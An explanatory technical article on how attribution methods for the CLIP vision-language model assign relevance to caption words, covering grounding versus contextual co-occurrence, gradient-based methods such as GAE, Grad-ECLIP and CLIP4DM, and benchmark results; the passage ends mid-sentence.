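# Why CLIP gives relevance to incidental and hallucinated caption words, and how to tell grounding from co-occurrence

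## How CLIP compares an image with a caption, and what a word's relevance means

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a machine-learning model that takes an image and a piece of text and returns a single score for how well they match. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. People use the score to search photo collections with a typed phrase, sort pictures into categories the model wasn't specifically trained to recognize, and grade captions written by other programs. Developers also build the part of CLIP that processes images into larger models that answer questions about pictures.

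CLIP's single score for an image and a caption doesn't show what produced it. Explanation methods try to show this by dividing the score among the words of the caption, the parts of the image, or a list of concepts. The results often look sensible, but sometimes a word for the background, or for something that isn't in the picture, gets a sizeable share.

Suppose a photograph shows a horse in a field, with sky above it and no tree in the frame, and the caption reads "a horse in a field near a tree under a blue sky". "Sky" is an incidental word, since it names something visible that is not the main subject. "Tree" is a hallucinated word, since it names something that is not in the image. If an explanation method gives both words a positive relevance score, the meaning of that score depends on what CLIP computes and on which of several quantities the score measures.

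### Two encoders and one product

CLIP consists of two separate neural networks. The image encoder turns the photograph into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns the caption into another vector of the same length. *CLIPScore* (Hessel et al., 2021), a method for grading captions, uses the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, whose vectors each have 512 numbers.

That version takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into a 7-by-7 grid of square patches. If the sky fills the top two rows of the grid, it accounts for 14 of the 49 patches. A transformer, a type of network in which elements draw information from one another through attention, then processes the patches through 12 layers. It also processes an extra element, the class token, which corresponds to no patch and gathers information from all of them. According to *From What to How* (2025), a study of CLIP's internal components,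 CLIP then keeps only the class token, normalises it, and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce the pooled image vector. Radford and colleagues also trained versions with an older type of image network, which pool the image differently but also produce a single vector.

CLIP lowercases the caption and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 49,152. The twelve words of the horse caption are common enough that each is probably one token. CLIP also adds a special marker at each end of the sequence. In the text encoder, attention lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. The internal vector at "horse" therefore holds nothing about a tree, while the vector at "sky" can hold information about every earlier word. Only the end marker comes after the whole caption. CLIP normalises and then projects the top-layer vector at that marker to produce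 the text vector.

The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the image vector $v$ and the text vector $t$:

$$s = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Training raises the scores of matching image-caption pairs and lowers the scores of mismatched ones.

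Neither encoder receives the other's input. Methods for explaining CLIP rely on this. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) needs it for a step in its derivation. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses it to save computing time. The method hides parts of the image in *m* ways and parts of the caption in *m* ways, runs each encoder *m* times, and combines the outputs into *m*² scores.

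The text vector of the horse caption is the same 512 numbers whether the photo shows a treeless field, an orchard or a kitchen. Each encoder processes its input without access to the other's, so the text encoder can't discount "tree" when the photo lacks one, and mentioning a tree in the caption doesn't change the image vector. CLIP combines the two vectors only at the end, when it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the 512 products. By then, neither vector has a separate entry for "tree". CLIP therefore contains no relevance score for individual words. Any such score has to come from a further procedure, and these procedures differ considerably.

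### Four quantities under one name

The simplest procedure is to encode "tree" by itself, or in a template such as "a photo of a tree", and take its CLIP score with the photo. *Clarify* (2024) uses CLIP to find misleading cues in image datasets, and calls the similarity between an image and any text "relevance". *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) grades captions with such scores. It extracts the nouns, scores each one alone, and averages those scores with the score of the full sentence. The horse caption gets five scores, one for the sentence and one each for "horse", "field", "tree" and "sky". The score for "tree" measures how well the word alone fits the photo, and it would be the same if the caption had never mentioned a tree.

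Another procedure starts from the whole caption's score and estimates how much each word contributed to it. *No Token Left Behind* (Paiss, Chefer and Wolf, 2022) computes a value for each token and gives a word the highest value among its tokens. To measure how much a category name drives the score, it then divides the name's value by the total for the other words. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) rescales the text values to sum to 1, so the average in a twelve-word caption is about 0.083, and a value of 0.08 for "tree" is close to average. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) uses signed values, where a negative value marks a token that lowers the score. The same model, photo and caption could therefore give "tree" a negative value under one convention and a positive fraction under another.

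Other methods assign credit to pairs of inputs. Moeller and colleagues compute a value for every combination of a text token and an image patch. With twelve words and 49 patches, the horse photo has 588 such values, and adding up those that pair "sky" with the top two rows of patches gives a score for that word and region. Baniecki and colleagues also assign values to pairs, including pairs within the image and within the caption, but they keep a constant and a term for each single token as well. Pair scores show which parts of the photo contribute to a word's score. There is an obvious region to check for "sky" but not for "tree", so a high value for "tree" with the patches along the horizon would show that CLIP associates the word with the horizon.

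Concept methods may not need a caption. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rebuild the image vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a dictionary of 15,000 one- and two-word concepts. They recommend roughly 10 to 30 entries per image. "Tree" may appear in the list for the horse photo because its direction helps to rebuild the vector. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) includes a language-model prompt containing lists of this type, where values such as 0.51 for "mountain peak" and 0.37 for "hiker" are labelled "relevance score". *From What to How* attributes the CLIP score itself to components inside the image encoder, so it does use the text.

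Editing the caption changes some of these quantities but not others. Deleting "near a tree" leaves the CLIP score of the bare word "tree" and its SpLiCE weight unchanged, since neither calculation used the caption. The share of the caption's score that went to "tree" no longer exists. The shares of "horse" and "sky" may change, and so may the pair values for "sky" with the upper patches, even though the photo is the same. If the original caption is restored and "oak" and "hedge" are added to SpLiCE's dictionary, the SpLiCE weight of "tree" may fall, because the new entries can represent some of what "tree" represented before. The other three quantities stay the same.

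"Relevance" is most safely used for the share of a CLIP score that an explanation method assigns to a word, an image region or a concept. The figure for a word on its own is its CLIP score, and a SpLiCE weight is a concept's weight in the image vector. A high CLIP score for "tree" alone therefore does not confirm that "tree" has a high share of the caption's score, and the word's presence on SpLiCE's list does not confirm either.

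### Grounding and contextual co-occurrence

Most readers want to know whether "tree" got its relevance score because of a tree in the image. Answering that requires a comparison that shows what would change the score.

A word shows grounding when its score depends on whether the thing it names is visible. Adding a tree to the horse photo, with nothing else changed, should raise the score for "tree". Painting out only the sky should lower the score for "sky". A word shows contextual co-occurrence when its score depends on things that usually appear with its object, whether or not the object is there. If neither picture contains a tree, but replacing the field with a bare studio floor lowers the score for "tree", the field was contributing to that score.

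Both can hold at once. Here are some invented scores for the word "tree":

| | Horse in a field | Horse in a studio |
|---|---|---|
| Tree visible | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| No tree | 0.22 | 0.18 |

A visible tree raises the score by 0.04 in either setting, which is grounding, and the field raises it by 0.04 with or without a tree, which is co-occurrence. The treeless field and the studio with a tree therefore both score 0.22, and the score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

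Real backgrounds seem to work this way. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) averaged CLIP's category predictions over all images that shared a background. CLIP tended to predict "locomotive" and "bullet train" for railway tracks, even when the labelled object had nothing to do with trains, and "vulture" and "airship" for sky. These are category labels in a classification task, so supposing that the word "tree" in a caption gains from a field in the same way is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

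Moeller and colleagues use "grounding" in another sense, to mean matching phrases to the corresponding parts of an image. They measure it by checking whether a word's credit falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. If the credit for "sky" lands on the sky, the test still doesn't show how far the score would fall without the sky. They urge caution about such conclusions, citing proofs of basic limits on attribution methods, especially for inferring what would happen if a feature were different. The box test also can't be applied to "tree", because there is no tree to draw a box around. Context can affect the results even for objects that are present. The group found that about half of the cases with little credit inside the box were visually correlated scenes such as bathrooms, offices and baseball courts.

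### Why a figure above zero shows neither

A positive CLIP score for "tree" does not show that CLIP found a tree in the image, because nearly any text scores above zero with nearly any image. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine between an image and a caption. Their values ran from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4, and they multiply these by 2.5 to spread them over a more readable range. Bhalla and colleagues report that cosines between images and captions cluster closer to zero than those between two images or two captions, which is consistent with a low, mostly positive range. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) reports that true pairs score higher than mismatched ones but still far below 1.

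The reason is that CLIP's vectors are concentrated in certain directions. If text vectors pointed evenly in all directions, unrelated captions would have an average cosine near zero. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, compared 5,000 captions with one another at the final layer of CLIP's text encoder and found an average cosine of 0.51 and a minimum of 0.01, so even captions about different things tend to point in similar directions. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that image vectors and text vectors form two separate shells, neither centred on the origin. The distance from the origin to each shell's centre was about equal to the spread of the vectors around that centre (0.94 times the spread for images, 1.03 for text). Part of every CLIP score therefore reflects the positions of the two shells, whatever the caption names.

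Explanation methods choose their own zero, and it is usually a blank. Moeller and colleagues use a black image $r_a$ and a text of padding tokens $r_b$. For an image $a$ and a caption $b$ with score $f(a,b)$, their pair values add up to

$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

and these values account for the CLIP score itself only if the three terms with a blank in them are close to zero. Baniecki and colleagues, in the curves they use to test explanations, set 0% at the score of the fully masked input and 100% at the score of the original. A partly masked input can then fall below 0%, which means that it scores worse than a blank.

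Under either scheme, a positive value for "tree" is relative to a blank, which is a poor substitute for a field without a tree. Blacking out the photo removes the horse, the field and the sky along with any tree, so whatever "tree" gained from the field counts in its favour. SpLiCE instead subtracts the average image vector and the average concept vector, which gives a more sensible zero point. It then forbids negative weights, so even an absent concept can't get a weight below zero.

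It is more useful to compare the score for "tree" on the original photo with its score on the same field with a tree added. A comparison with another absent word, such as "boat", on the original photo is easier to make but harder to interpret. If "tree" scores higher than "boat", the field may be the reason, or the two words may score differently on photos in general.

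## How relevance is assigned to single caption words

First-order attribution methods, which score caption words one at a time, derive a word's relevance from the steps that turned the caption into a vector. Each layer of the text encoder has several attention heads, and each head gives every token a set of weights, adding up to 1, over the tokens it can draw on. The end marker's final vector becomes the text vector, so the methods measure how heavily the end marker draws on each word and whether this raises or lowers the CLIP score. They differ mainly in how they treat words that lower it.

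### Gradient times attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) proposed a method for explaining any transformer, known as GAE, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. They tested it on models that answer questions about images, detect objects or classify images, but not on CLIP. Paiss and colleagues later applied it to CLIP captions.

For the horse caption, the procedure starts with the ordinary CLIP score $s$. Each head $h$ in a layer has an attention map $A^h$, a square table with one row and one column per token. The row for "sky" lists how strongly "sky" attends to "horse", "field" and the other earlier words. Backpropagation then gives a gradient for each entry, which is the rate at which the score would rise if only that entry increased slightly. GAE multiplies each entry by its gradient. If the end marker attends to "tree"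 with a weight of 0.10 and the gradient is −0.5, the product is −0.05, which suggests that attending to "tree" lowered the score. The product is only an estimate because the weights in a row must add up to 1, so no weight can change on its own.

GAE then sets the negative products to zero and averages what is left over the $H$ heads:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\left(0,\; \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^h} \odot A^h\right)$$

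The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Chefer and colleagues use the gradients because heads differ in importance, so a plain average of the attention maps would give a distorted result.

To connect the layers, GAE keeps a running table $R$. Before the first layer, $R$ has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, meaning that each token contains only itself. Every layer then updates it:

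$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

Suppose $\bar{A}$ has a value of 0.2 for "sky" drawing on "horse" in one layer, and 0.1 for the end marker drawing on "sky" in the next. The end marker's row in $R$ gains 0.1 for "sky" and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for "horse", because some of what the end marker took from the position of "sky" had come from "horse". After the last layer, the end marker's row holds one relevance value per token.

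The text encoder never receives the photo, so a caption's attention maps are the same for every photo. Only the gradients differ, because they depend on the direction of the image vector. A positive product of attention and gradient for "tree" therefore means that what the encoder took from that position moved the text vector towards the image vector.

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 questions about images by removing tokens in order of relevance. If the order is good, accuracy falls quickly when the most relevant tokens are removed first and slowly when they are removed last. This tests how the tokens rank against one another, but not whether a particular word's relevance should be positive or negative. Huang, Jia and colleagues (2023) objected in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* that such methods give equal weight to the relevance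 they add at each step.

### Grad-ECLIP's word scores

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed *Grad-ECLIP* specifically to explain CLIP. They found that methods based on attention maps explained CLIP poorly, and suspected this was because a few tokens receive nearly all the attention weight. Grad-ECLIP also uses the content the end marker receives from each token.

In each layer, every token $i$ has a value vector $v_i$, which holds the content that other tokens can take from it. The end marker's attention output $o$ is a weighted sum of these vectors. Grad-ECLIP computes the gradient $w_c$ of the CLIP score with respect to each entry $c$ of $o$, and gives token $i$ the value

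$$H_i = \max\left(0,\; \lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\right)$$

The sum is positive if the token's content raises the score. The factor $\lambda_i$ replaces the attention weight. Zhao and colleagues compute it by rescaling the raw matches between the end marker and each token so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With raw matches of 10, 7 and 3, ordinary attention would give weights of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.001, whereas the rescaled values are 1, 0.57 and 0. A word with very little attention weight can therefore get a considerable share of the explanation.

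For captions, Grad-ECLIP adds up these values over the last eight of the text encoder's twelve layers. Zhao and colleagues chose eight because it did best in a test on COCO, a large collection of everyday photos with captions written by people. They deleted or inserted caption words one at a time, over five steps, and measured how well CLIP matched the photos with their captions. Deleting the words that Grad-ECLIP ranked highest left an average image-retrieval score of 0.100, against 0.108 for GAE, where lower is better. Inserting them gave 0.129 against 0.115, where higher is better. Grad-ECLIP also did better at retrieving captions, with 0.177 against 0.208 for deletion and 0.254 against 0.230 for insertion. These gains are modest, and the test has little bearing on words for absent objects because most COCO captions describe their photos correctly.

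### How the word for an absent object can come out positive

Sometimes "tree" gets positive relevance because CLIP scores an image of a treeless field higher when the caption mentions a tree. This is contextual co-occurrence inside CLIP, and an accurate explanation should include it. But "tree" can also get positive relevance when its overall effect on the score is negative.

Take a layer with two heads. In one, the end marker's use of "tree" contributes +0.03 to the score. In the other it contributes −0.05. These are illustrative numbers:

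| | Head A | Head B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative values kept | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Negative values dropped | +0.03 | 0 | +0.015 |

The word "tree" lowers the score when its negative value is kept, but GAE drops that value before averaging, so the word ends up with positive relevance. Under this rule, no word can have negative relevance, and one positive entry in one head is enough to make a word's relevance positive. Chefer and colleagues criticise an earlier method, attention rollout, for not distinguishing positive contributions from negative ones, so that relevance accumulates where it should cancel. GAE distinguishes them but discards the negative ones, so they still can't cancel the positive ones.

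Paiss and colleagues examined photos that CLIP misclassified when using automatically learned prompts. For a photo labelled as a jigsaw puzzle, CLIP chose "maraca", and the relevance map highlights part of that word. The group's training method penalises relevance on incorrect class names because those names don't correspond to the image, but the map still highlights part of "maraca" with prompts trained this way. The words around the class name were learned vectors, not ordinary English, so the example doesn't show how often this happens in normal captions.

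Grad-ECLIP drops negative values later, after adding up all the entries of a token's content within a layer. Positive and negative contributions within a layer can therefore cancel, so a token with contributions of +0.03 and −0.05 would get zero. It then adds up eight layers whose negative values have already been removed, so a token that contributes +0.03 in one layer and −0.05 in another still gets 0.03 from those two layers.

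Rescaling can also hide a negative value. Suppose a method that keeps negative values gives "horse" +0.02, "tree" −0.01 and "near" −0.04. If a program rescales these to a 0–1 range for display, "horse" becomes 1, "tree" becomes 0.5 and "near" becomes 0. A reader would see "tree" as half as relevant as "horse", though its original value was negative. Dividing by the highest value can make a word look relevant even when no word in the caption has much relevance. If the highest value is 0.0003 and "tree" has 0.0002, "tree" becomes 0.67.

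Zhao and colleagues used this second kind of rescaling, with the top word in each caption set to 1, to study which words CLIP relies on. They took the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of COCO captions and compared each word's average importance with people's ratings of how concrete it is. Concreteness accounted for about a third of the variation in importance ($r^2$ = 0.32). They saw no obvious link between importance and how common a word is, but they had to estimate word frequency from a substitute text collection because CLIP's training data isn't public. "Tree" and "sky" name concrete things, so they should tend to get more relevance than "near" or "under". The analysis can't separate the effect of a word's concreteness from the effect of the object being visible, because the objects named in these captions were usually in the image.

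Relevance is assigned to a position in the caption, but attention also brings information from earlier words into that position. If the end marker draws on the position of "tree" and the score rises, the cause may be information from "horse" held there. GAE is meant to pass this credit back through its running table, but in the example above "sky" kept 0.1 and "horse" received only 0.02 through it. Grad-ECLIP credits the position directly in each layer. "Sky" is the last word in the caption, so its position is the most exposed to this mixing.

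### Keeping the negative values

*Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (Nam, Im and colleagues, 2024) modifies GAE to find caption words that don't match the image. Its method, CLIP4DM, keeps the negative products and treats them as signs of a mismatch. In the two-head case, "tree" would get −0.01.

Keeping the signs makes GAE's running table hard to interpret, because two negative values multiply to a positive one. CLIP4DM therefore averages the signed maps over the last three layers of the text encoder instead of multiplying layers together, then takes the end marker's row. This makes the signs easier to interpret, but the method no longer traces information back to earlier words. A word's value $w_j$ is the average over its tokens, whereas Paiss and colleagues take the highest.

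CLIP4DM flags a word if its value is below a threshold, normally −0.00005. Nam and colleagues tested it on Rich-HF, a set of 955 prompts and AI-generated images in which people marked the words that didn't match the image. At the normal threshold, the larger of the two main models they tested had a precision of 0.487 and a recall of 0.231, so about half the flagged words were real mismatches, but the method missed more than three-quarters of the mismatches. At −0.00001, recall rose to 0.516 but precision fell to 0.365, so nearly two in three flagged words were false alarms. A negative value is therefore weak evidence that the thing is absent, especially when it is close to zero.

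The group also combined the flagged words with the CLIP score $s$ into a single grade for the caption:

$$\text{F-CLIPScore} = (1 - s)\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{flagged}} w_j$$

The grade is zero, the best possible, when no word is flagged, and negative otherwise. With a CLIP score of 0.25 and one flagged word at −0.0002, the grade is (1 − 0.25) × −0.0002 = −0.00015. On Rich-HF, the grade's correlation with human ratings of image-text match was 0.368, compared with 0.171 for the same model's CLIP score alone. The grade fails when the CLIP score is extremely low, because the gradients then spread over many words and few of them pass the threshold. A thoroughly wrong caption can therefore get a grade near zero.

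Several comparisons support the basic design. On the nocaps-FOIL benchmark, the method correctly picked out the wrong word in 71.6% of cases, compared with 42.3% when it used the gradient alone, without multiplying by attention. Nam and colleagues also tried dropping the positive products, the opposite of what GAE does, and got 69.8% when they did so before averaging over heads. Both signs therefore carry some useful information, though dropping the positive products reduced accuracy only slightly. This comparison doesn't measure how much GAE loses by dropping the negative ones.

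### Finding the wrong word

Nam and colleagues measured localization accuracy, the share of cases in which the method correctly identifies an erroneous word, on three benchmarks. FOIL takes human-written captions for COCO photos and replaces one noun with the name of something similar, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". Half of its 198,960 captions contain such a swap. nocaps-FOIL has 5,000 captions, half of them altered in the same way, and covers a wider range of objects. HAT has 400 captions written by captioning models, in which people marked the errors. About a third of these captions contain at least one error.

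For FOIL and nocaps-FOIL, CLIP4DM picks the word with the lowest value, regardless of the threshold. For HAT, it joins neighbouring flagged words into phrases and picks the phrase with the lowest average. Any genuine error counts as a hit. The table also includes ALOHa, which compares the objects in a caption with reference captions and the output of an object detector.

| Benchmark | Source of the errors | CLIP4DM, ViT-H/14 | CLIP4DM, ViT-B/32 | ALOHa |
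|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | One noun swapped by rule | 0.836 | 0.732 | 0.400 |
| nocaps-FOIL | Usually one noun swapped by rule | 0.716 | 0.603 | 0.452 |
| HAT | Captioning models' own mistakes | 0.348 | 0.193 | 0.203 |

FOIL captions average 10.7 words, so a random guess would be right about once in eleven tries. Both versions of CLIP do much better than that, so they contain a lot of information about which noun is wrong. Accuracy on nocaps-FOIL was higher for objects unlike those in COCO (0.748 for ViT-H/14) than for COCO-like ones (0.661). Nam and colleagues attribute this to the varied web text in CLIP's training data.

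ViT-H/14 is the larger model, but it was also trained on different data, the public collection LAION-2B. The group also tested a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B, which scored 0.667 on nocaps-FOIL, compared with 0.602 for OpenAI's version in the same experiment. More than half of the gap between the two models in the table therefore seems to come from the training data rather than size.

### Why accuracy falls on machine-written captions

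Other methods besides CLIP4DM also lose accuracy from FOIL to HAT. ALOHa's accuracy drops by about half, and the accuracy of CHAIR, which uses the images' ground-truth object labels, drops from 0.790 to 0.067. HAT's errors include wrong attributes, relations and actions as well as objects, and Nam and colleagues found CLIP4DM weak on adjectives such as "busy" and verbs such as "holding". HAT captions also average about 13.6 words, and a typical faulty one has two wrong words, so picking a word at random would succeed roughly one time in seven. That isn't far below the 0.193 that ViT-B/32 achieved, though the comparison is rough because HAT scores phrases.

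Some of the gap arises because the group chose the method's settings partly on FOIL's training captions, which gives it an advantage on FOIL. HAT is also small, with about 136 captions that contain an error. If accuracy counts only those, the 0.348 figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Even the top of that range is far below the FOIL result.

How the errors arise probably matters as well. In FOIL, a wrong word replaces the name of an object in the photo. For example, the caption has "bicycle" where the photo shows a motorcycle, so the image vector contains strong evidence for another word. A captioning model can instead add something that isn't visible in the photo, and several HAT captions list extras after "possibly", such as a hat or a wall mural. The added thing will often suit the scene because the scene prompted it. "Tree" in the horse caption is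 an error of this sort. If CLIP associates words with their usual surroundings, such errors should be harder to find than swaps. However, FOIL's substitutes often suit the scene too, and Nam and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

However, they got a better result for F-CLIPScore on part of SugarCrepe, a benchmark that tests whether a model scores a correct caption above a slightly altered one. When the alteration added an object, F-CLIPScore scored the correct caption higher in 88.9% of cases, compared with 78.3% for the plain CLIP score. When the alteration replaced an object, it did slightly worse than the plain score (92.1% against 94.1%). So signed relevance can help with added objects, at least when there is a correct caption to compare with, and HAT doesn't provide one.

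F-CLIPScore also raised false alarms on scenery in HAT. Nam and colleagues examined correct captions that it scored badly and found that the flagged words, such as "sky" and "lush green forest", were mostly background elements, small or indistinct objects, and descriptive phrases. They attribute this to CLIP's bias toward the foreground. As a result, F-CLIPScore hardly separated the faulty captions from the correct ones. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks faulty captions ahead of correct ones, was 0.360 with ViT-H/14, compared with about 0.34 for a random ranking. On FOIL it was 0.806, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking.

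For incidental words, keeping the negative values replaces one kind of error with another. GAE can give "tree" positive relevance when the tree is absent and the word lowers the score, while CLIP4DM can give "sky" a negative value when the sky is clearly visible. The evidence on scenery consists of selected examples, with no error rate for either word, so it shows that these mistakes occur but not how often.

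CLIP4DM's other results are similarly mixed. On SeeTRUE-Feedback, which tests whether a method can extract the part of a caption that conflicts with the image, ViT-H/14 scored 0.660, compared with 0.560 for the best baseline without special training and 0.785 for the best fine-tuned one. On Rich-HF, a combined measure of precision and recall was 0.393 for nouns but only 0.177 for prepositions and 0.132 for numbers. On MMVP, a set of visual distinctions that are difficult for CLIP, F-CLIPScore averaged 24.4%, compared with 17.8% for the plain score, though it did worse on colour.

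### Deleting a word and rescoring

A simpler way to find out what a word contributes is to delete it and compute the CLIP score again. This needs no gradients, and it shows whether the word raised or lowered the score. If the score rises when "tree" is deleted, "tree" was lowering it.

Nam and colleagues tested deletion on nocaps-FOIL with ViT-H/14, picking the word whose removal raised the score most. This correctly identified the wrong word in the caption in 56.6% of cases, compared with 71.6% for CLIP4DM, although the paper's text describes deletion as the more accurate method. Deletion was also about ten times slower than CLIP4DM because each word needs its own pass through the text encoder.

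Deleting a word changes the rest of the caption too, which weakens the method. Without "tree", the caption reads "a horse in a field near a under a blue sky", which is ungrammatical. Every later word moves forward by one position, and the vectors for "under", "blue" and "sky" change because they were computed partly from "tree". Deletion also shortens the caption, and Nam and colleagues suggest that longer captions tend to get higher CLIP scores whether or not they are correct. If so, deleting almost any word would lower the score a little and make the word look useful.

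Deleting the whole phrase "near a tree" keeps the caption grammatical, unlike deleting only "tree", but the two edits can give opposite results. Suppose, for illustration, that the full caption scores 0.300, the caption without "tree" scores 0.296, and the caption without "near a tree" scores 0.304. The first edit suggests that "tree" raised the score by 0.004, while the second suggests that it lowered the score by the same amount. Neither difference measures the effect of "tree" alone, because the first edit also breaks the grammar and the second also removes "near" and "a".

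Such side effects matter because a wrong word may lower the score only a little. Using 60 COCO photos, Zhao and colleagues compared the CLIP score of a single matching word, such as "horse", with that of a phrase containing a mismatched one, such as "white horse" for a photo without a white horse. The phrase usually scored lower, but only slightly. The mismatched word's own score explained just 11% of the variation in the phrase's score, compared with 61% for matching words. The mismatched words were adjectives and verbs in short phrases, so applying this to "tree" in a full caption is an extrapolation. If it holds, mentioning an absent tree could easily lower the score by less than breaking the sentence changes it.

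The same problem affects the tests that compare explanation methods. Chefer et al. and Zhao et al. judge a ranking of words by removing the words in order, so their results also depend on how a model handles damaged sentences. Because the photo stays the same throughout, deletion can't test for grounding.

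## Parts of the score that do not depend on the named object

A word can get relevance from a part of the CLIP score that would be about the same for any other word. People can easily miss this when they score "tree" and "sky" separately and compare the results as percentages, or when they make a heatmap of the patches that best match a word.

### The shared text component

CLIP's text vectors tend to point in similar directions, so it helps to write the vector for a word $w$ as a sum of two parts. The shared text component $c$ is what nearly all texts have in common, and the remainder $r_w$ is specific to the word. If the text vector and the image vector $v$ both have length 1, the CLIP score is

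$$s_w = v \cdot (c + r_w) = v \cdot c + v \cdot r_w$$

The first product is the same for every word scored against a given photo. Suppose it is 0.18 for the horse photo, with these invented values for the second product:

| Word | Shared part | Word-specific part | CLIP score | Score as % of "horse" | Word-specific part as % of "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 100% | 100% |
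| sky | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 78% | 33% |
| tree | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 70% | 11% |

The raw scores make "tree" look 70% as relevant as "horse", though the photo has no tree. Subtracting the shared part lowers this to 11%. The subtraction changes ratios and shares but not the order of the words or the gaps between them, so "horse" still scores 0.08 higher than "tree".

The shared part can also differ from photo to photo. If it were 0.21 for a kitchen photo, an unrelated word with a remainder of 0.01 would score 0.22, more than the visible sky scores in the horse photo. A fixed cut-off for "present" would then misclassify at least one of the two words.

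Averaging the text vectors of a large vocabulary gives an estimate of $c$. The product $v \cdot c$ is then the photo's average CLIP score over all those words. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 between captions, which gives a rough length for $c$. For many vectors of length 1, the squared length of their average is about equal to the average cosine between pairs, so $c$ would have a length of about $\sqrt{0.51} \approx 0.71$ and account for about half the squared length of a typical text vector. The average cosine between single words may be different. The value of $v \cdot c$ also depends on the angle between $c$ and the image vector.

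The remainder isn't pure grounding either, since the 0.01 left for "tree" could still come from the field.

### The empty-string experiment

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, gave CLIP a text with no words, only the start and end markers. They compared patch-text maps, which they made by computing the cosine between the image encoder's output vector for each patch and the text vector, then rescaling the results so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. A patch-text map is not a breakdown of the CLIP score, because the score uses only the class token.

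The map for the empty text looked much like the maps for correct labels, and both had spots of high similarity in places unrelated to the label. On PASCAL Context, a set of photos with pixel-level labels, the group also measured how far the correct labels' maps were from the empty-text map and from a map of zeros. They concluded that CLIP's patch similarities depend heavily on features unrelated to any category. The map of zeros is a weak comparison, because two maps that both run from 0 to 1 will usually be closer to each other than to a map of zeros. Comparing the correct labels' maps with maps for absent objects would have been a harder test.

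Li and colleagues then built a correction into a method called CLIP Surgery. For each patch, it subtracts an average of the patch's similarities to all the words on a list. If $m_{ik}$ is the cosine between patch $i$ and word $k$, their formulas reduce to

$$S_{ik} = m_{ik} - \sum_j p_j\, m_{ij}$$

The weights $p_j$ add up to 1 and are larger for words that fit the whole image better, though they are nearly equal at the group's setting. The same formula works for whole-image scores, with the class token in place of a patch. For the three words in the table, the weights are about 0.37, 0.32 and 0.31, and the weighted average is 0.226. The corrected values are 0.044 for "horse", −0.016 for "sky" and −0.036 for "tree".

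"Sky" is negative although the sky is visible, because zero is the average of the listed words and "horse" raises that average. Adding two absent words that score 0.18 each would lower the average to 0.208 and make "sky" slightly positive. A corrected value depends on the list, and if the list is short and its words are mostly correct, some of them will fall below zero.

For a single text, such as a full caption, with no list to average over, Li and colleagues instead subtract each patch's similarity to the empty text. The zero point then doesn't depend on which texts are in a list. This method assumes that the empty text's vector is a good approximation of what all texts share. The similarity of the maps supports that assumption but doesn't prove it.

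The subtraction helped most in comparisons between images. Li and colleagues tested how well CLIP's scores identify the labels that apply to a photo, using mean average precision, where 100% is perfect. The subtraction raised it from 47.1% to 52.6% on PASCAL Context and from 35.6% to 47.2% on NUS-Wide, another collection of photos with several labels each. The subtraction can't reorder the words for a single image, so the gain must come from making scores more comparable across images. Some of it may also come from dropping the softmax, a rescaling step that the subtraction replaced.

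### Why raw patch maps come out reversed

In raw patch-text maps, the patches that show the named object often have lower values than the patches around it. Li, Wang and colleagues reported this for both transformer and convolutional versions of CLIP in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022). In a 2023 paper, they measured the gap as the average map value on the object minus the average elsewhere, on a scale from −100 to 100. All twenty results, across five versions of CLIP and four datasets, were negative, ranging from −9.9 to −27.9.

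A map for "horse" may therefore be brightest on the sky. Because the reversal is so general, a bright sky is not evidence of contextual co-occurrence, in which CLIP would recognise horses by the open sky behind them. By the same logic, a map for "sky" might be darker on the sky than on the horse. This is an extrapolation, because the figures are averages over many labels and most of the datasets label only objects.

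One of several competing explanations, proposed by Li and colleagues in 2022, is that the reversal comes from pooling patches into one image vector. They froze CLIP, then added and trained new projection layers with different kinds of pooling. The reversal remained with attention pooling and average pooling but disappeared with max pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each channel (each position in the vector). For every channel, they also located the patch whose value was closest to the pooled value. With average-like pooling, these patches were scattered over both object and background. The group called this "semantic shift" and argued that it causes text to match the wrong regions. The scatter is weak evidence for that claim, since the patch closest to an average will often be one with a middling value, wherever it is in the image.

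In 2023, Li and colleagues pointed to the attention between patches. A patch decides where to draw information from by comparing two sets of vectors, queries and keys, and then takes in the value vectors:

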